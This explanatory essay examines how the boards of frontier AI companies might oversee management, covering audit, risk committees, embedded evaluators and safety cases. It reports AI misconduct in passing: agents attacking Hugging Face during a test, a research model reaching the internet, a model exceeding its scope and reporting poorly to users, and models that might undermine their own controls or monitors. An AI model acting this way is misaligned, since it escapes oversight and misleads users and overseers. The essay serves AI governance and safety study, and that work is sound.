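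| June 2019 | Axon: face recognition on body cameras | Unreliable technology | About six years, until a police trial | Axon | Outside ethics board advised against it |
| 2020–21 | Google: AI for lending and reading emotions | Bias and cultural insensitivity | Refused or blocked | Staff committees | None known above staff level |
| 2021 | Microsoft: voice imitation | Possible deception | Sold with restrictions | Staff committee | None known above staff level |
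| June 2022 | Axon: Taser drones | Ethics board's objections and public criticism | Project paused | Axon | Ethics board voted against a trial; nine members resigned |
| By May 2026 | OpenAI: two unnamed models | Not public | Not public | Safety and Security Committee | Two formal requests for delay |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: release of Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Selected organisations only | Anthropic | Trustees reportedly encouraged it |
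| July–August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Management, with Altman announcing it | None known |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: internal work on Astra, and its release | Possible critical hacking ability | Release began on 3 September | Management | None known |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training | Followed unauthorised access during tests | Several weeks | Anthropic | None known |
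| Disclosed by September 2026 | Meta: launch of a Muse model | Safety and security | Not clear | Zuckerberg announced it | None known |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and other work with its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Management | None known |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its scope and poor reporting to users | No end publicly known | Management, with Jain explaining it | None known |
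| Disclosed November 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Until the classifiers improve | Amodei, for the company | None known |
| Disclosed November 2026 | Anthropic: full internal deployment of one model | More testing and monitoring needed | Not public | Amodei, for the company | None known |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: training of its next model | Higher safety and security standards | At least six weeks | Amodei, for the company | None known |

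### Did boards restrain management?

Public evidence suggests that management, rather than boards, made most of the decisions to stop or delay AI projects. These decisions usually followed an accident or an alarming test, and most of the delays since July 2026 whose length is known lasted weeks. The only known cases in which a group of directors formally requested a delay involved two OpenAI models, which Kolter's committee delayed. Kolter said management did not resist, so there is no publicly known case of a board stopping an AI project against a chief executive's wishes.

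Many of the recent restraints also applied to work other than release, the stage where directors have the clearest authority. Six of the last nine rows in the table concern training, testing or internal use, at least in part. The OpenAI committee's explicit power covers release, and Anthropic's board has no published approval rule for release or for this other work. Executives can stop such work by instructing their staff, whereas directors would first have to learn about it and agree to intervene.

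Management may announce a decision that it did not make alone. Jain's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the bar is consistent with three possibilities. The committee might already have refused to approve the model. Management might have withdrawn it because it expected a refusal, in which case the committee influenced the decision without having to act. Or the committee might have learned of the decision only after it was made.

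### What confidentiality hides

The public learned of the OpenAI committee's two requests only through Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. There is no comparable count for the months since, when OpenAI twice paused training and shelved a model. If other boards have intervened, they may never have had a reason to disclose it.

A calculation shows how little the silence may prove. Let *b* be the share of restraints that a board really caused, and *d* the chance that the public learns of the board's role in each such case. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no board involvement in *n* cases is

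(1 − *b* × *d*)ⁿ

Suppose boards caused half of the nine most recent restraints in the table. If the public learns of a board's role 10% of the time, the chance of seeing no board role in any of the nine is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. If the public learns of it 80% of the time, the chance falls to 0.6⁹, or about 1%. The lack of evidence would therefore be a strong sign that boards weren't involved only if companies normally disclosed what their boards did. The way Kolter's two requests became public suggests that they don't. The calculation also assumes the cases are independent, which they aren't really, because OpenAI and Anthropic account for eight of the nine and each probably handles disclosure similarly each time.

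Secrecy can also make boards look stronger than they are. Companies have a reason to announce pauses that make them seem responsible, but little reason to disclose that directors approved a dangerous project or that management rejected a request to stop one. For example, two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, but their warning reportedly did not lead to a pause, and the public learned about it from a newspaper. A list of stopped or delayed projects leaves out those that should have been stopped but weren't, so it can't show how often oversight works.

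The number of announced pauses is a poor guide to how much companies have slowed down, because it doesn't show what they would have done otherwise. A six-week delay means little if the project was already running late. Denis Newman-Griffis, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wants governments to set enforceable rules. His claim is hard to test without knowing what companies would have done anyway.

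## What would give boards better information and more usable power?

To do more than hear about pauses that management chose, directors need evidence that management hasn't selected and decisions that require their approval. Internal auditors, engineers hired by the board and embedded evaluators could supply the evidence. Safety cases and approval rules could stop work until directors agree.

### Auditors who report to the board

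An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work. Its members are employees, but they report to the directors, usually through the audit committee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that AI companies need such a team because part-time directors rely on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear.

Internal audit is part of a system that most listed companies use, formerly called the "three lines of defense". The people who make and sell the products manage the risks of their own work. Specialist risk staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and tell the board what they find. At OpenAI, the first group would include the researchers who train models, and the second would include the Safety Advisory Group.

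If a head of risk told directors that a model is unlikely to help hackers, the head of audit would tell them how far to trust that claim. Schuett suggests that auditors examine how staff choose tests, challenge biased readings of the results, and attend meetings to see whether the company follows its own safety rules. Auditors could also receive complaints from employees who don't trust management.

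Paying twenty auditors an illustrative $1 million each a year would take less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Finding people who understand both auditing and frontier models would be harder than paying them. Schuett admits that audits add friction, that their value depends on the auditors' ability, and that senior management can capture the team. An auditor who hopes for a research job at the same company has a reason to be lenient. Management could also cut the budget or steer auditors towards harmless subjects, so the board would need to choose the head of audit and set the team's pay.

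### A risk committee with its own engineers

An auditor may find that a test of a model's hacking ability was too weak, but directors still have to work out how dangerous the model is. A board committee could hire a few engineers to read the original records and repeat important tests. The engineers would report to the committee's chair, who would decide their pay and promotion.

If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee hired its own engineers to test models, it would not have to rely on employees who report to Sam Altman. It would have to outbid AI companies for those engineers and would need enough computing power to run the tests.

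Management could still delay access or claim that a system was too sensitive to open, so the engineers would need permanent access like that of the company's own safety researchers. A chief executive might volunteer less to a committee equipped this way, but the committee would also rely less on him for information.

### The evidence from banks

Banks offer some evidence on whether stronger risk oversight changes what a company does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act led the Federal Reserve to require risk committees on the boards of large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Under the Federal Reserve's 2014 rule for the largest of these companies, an independent director must chair the committee, which must meet at least quarterly. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex company. The chief risk officer reports to both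 the committee and the chief executive, so the board doesn't have to rely on the chief executive alone for information about risk.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 large, publicly traded US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010, before the Federal Reserve's rule. They built an index of the strength and independence of each company's risk function. The index rose if the company had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive and well paid compared with the chief executive. It also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether the committee's independent directors had banking experience.

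Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares lost less on their worst days. Over the whole period, a higher score one year went with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets the next.

The study doesn't prove that the risk officers caused these results. A cautious company may both make safer loans and give its risk officer more authority. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between companies. But if a new chief executive cut risky lending and promoted the risk officer in the same year, the effects of the two changes would still be hard to separate.

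Having a risk committee also doesn't guarantee good oversight. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had one, but went without a chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022. The bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review the following month found that the directors had not received adequate information from management and had not held management accountable.

The study's lesson about authority probably applies to AI companies too. A safety officer who ranks well below the head of research, and whom directors rarely meet, is unlikely to stop a valuable training run. The evidence on outcomes applies less well. Banks have decades of data on loans that went bad, while nobody has comparable data on models that escaped human control. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans fail, but much of the harm from an AI model could fall on outsiders. Banks also have government supervisors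 who can punish them for ignoring their risk officers.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. By then, a misaligned model might already have interfered with its successor. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but its point about timing is sound.

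METR tried the idea at Anthropic in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the later investigation at OpenAI, the investigators had less access in some respects, because they could not query the model involved or directly examine relevant infrastructure data.

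Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If evaluators reported only to that employee, management could still decide what directors heard.

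### How far the companies have kept their September pledges

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

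Neither news report describes a separate route from METR to Anthropic's directors or trustees. The directors and trustees can read what METR publishes, but by then management may have spent weeks preparing its response. Anthropic could fix this by promising to give METR's unredacted findings to the board and the trust as soon as they are ready.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A critical report could therefore cost Accenture much more than its fee for the evaluation. Several evaluators have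 argued in an open letter that anyone doing this job should have no other significant business with the company.

Altman had promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, fall well short of that. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks there from early December, and said in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

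| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model tests, including attempts to make models misbehave | Paid by Anthropic and owned by its business partner |
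| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine the company's controls | Free to talk only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a wider review of monitoring still to be agreed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
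| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce has the clearest route to OpenAI's directors. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so directors should see results about an internal model that the public cannot. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. But OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, so the committee would have to overrule management to get the evaluators access that OpenAI had refused.

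Apollo's terms show how evaluators can learn something without being able to report it. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

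Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said it was important for evaluators to interview employees, who can point out their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's narrower access might prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

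More access won't help if nobody has time to use it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get teams of them.

His objection applies more to rare faults than to common ones. Suppose the evaluators can read a random 5% of an agent's records. If 80 records show the same fault, the chance that they see at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. If only one record shows it, the chance is 5%. The evaluators can improve their odds by starting with the records that the company's monitors flag, but this won't help them find faults the monitors miss.

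### Safety cases before training continues

Even a well-informed board needs a way to stop a project that management wants to continue. It could require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before a training run passes agreed points. Staff would write the case, and someone independent would look for flaws in it. Training would stay paused unless a board committee approved the case.

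Apollo's four questions at OpenAI suggest what such an argument might contain. Staff might have to show that training had not rewarded the model for undermining its controls, that it had not done so in difficult tests, that it had not tried to during internal use, and that monitors would detect it planning to. Directors would then know which claim was weakest, which they could not learn from a general assurance that the model was safe.

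Anthropic's risk reports already contain arguments of this kind. In an outside review, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated AI research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A director with no research background could easily have found the survey reassuring.

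The delay depends on how often training stops. If a 100-day run pauses for three days after 25, 50 and 75 days, the reviews add nine days. The company could use the chips for other work during the pauses, so it wouldn't lose all that computing time. It could also continue training during a review if earlier evidence showed that the next stage was low-risk, although this would weaken the rule.

Management would still have a lot of influence, since its staff write the safety case and understand the model best. Managers could set the review points where they expect no trouble, or describe a new run as a minor extension of one the board had approved. OpenAI has run a safety cases programme, and Transluce will see some of its documents. But no leading AI company has publicly committed to stop training until its directors approve a safety case.

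### Board approval of internal deployment

A safety case for training doesn't determine how staff may use the finished model. Apollo's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined the governance of internal deployment more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. It noted that outside researchers know least about the models that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal models often have privileged access to company systems, while most legal obligations begin only when a company releases a model.

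A board could require staff to get its approval before using a new model for particularly dangerous work. Management would send the proposed uses, test results and safeguards to the safety committee. Approving every experiment would be impractical, so the rule should cover specific permissions, such as letting a model access the internet, control other agents or change the code that trains future models. Directors could approve limited use at first and expand it later.

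This might cause little delay at Anthropic, which is already testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained model helps develop others. A committee could decide during that wait. OpenAI would first have to settle whether its committee's authority over "deployment" covers internal use.

The wording of such a rule would matter a great deal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and management could plausibly have said that a test was not deployment. A rule based on what a model can reach would have been harder to avoid. Management could still divide a risky project into small requests, or ask for approval so late that refusal would waste months of work.

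### Delay, leaks and paperwork

All these proposals take researchers' time, and approval rules could also delay useful work. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing the burden of outside reviews with standard contracts and a company employee who coordinates access. A board can exempt small experiments by applying its approval rules only to the most capable models. Oversight may also save time if it prevents accidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and paused other work for 11 days after the September incident. Nine days of planned reviews would take less time than either pause, but they would save time only if they caught the problem.

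Companies have a stronger case on secrecy. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded staff could take valuable methods to rivals. A technical detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so companies and evaluators will sometimes disagree about a redaction in good faith. Companies can vet evaluators, supervise them, restrict what they take off site and make them wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues also argue that on-site work protects sensitive systems better than remote access.

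A company can keep secrets from the public and still share them with its directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's information confidential. Evaluators could publish a redacted report and give the board the full version, as Transluce plans to do. Fear of competitors would not justify a company's refusal to allow this.

More reports can also leave directors less able to act. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", which sets in when boards receive overlapping, uncoordinated reviews. Safety cases can fail in a similar way. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that writing the case had become largely a paperwork exercise, and that the people preparing it had assumed the plane was safe because the type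 had flown successfully for decades.

An AI company that has trained many models without a catastrophe could make the same mistake. Its directors could ask an independent critic to present the strongest objections, and withhold approval until management had answered them in writing. The directors would have to be willing to miss a launch date, because a committee that always approves on time gives staff little reason to write a better safety case.
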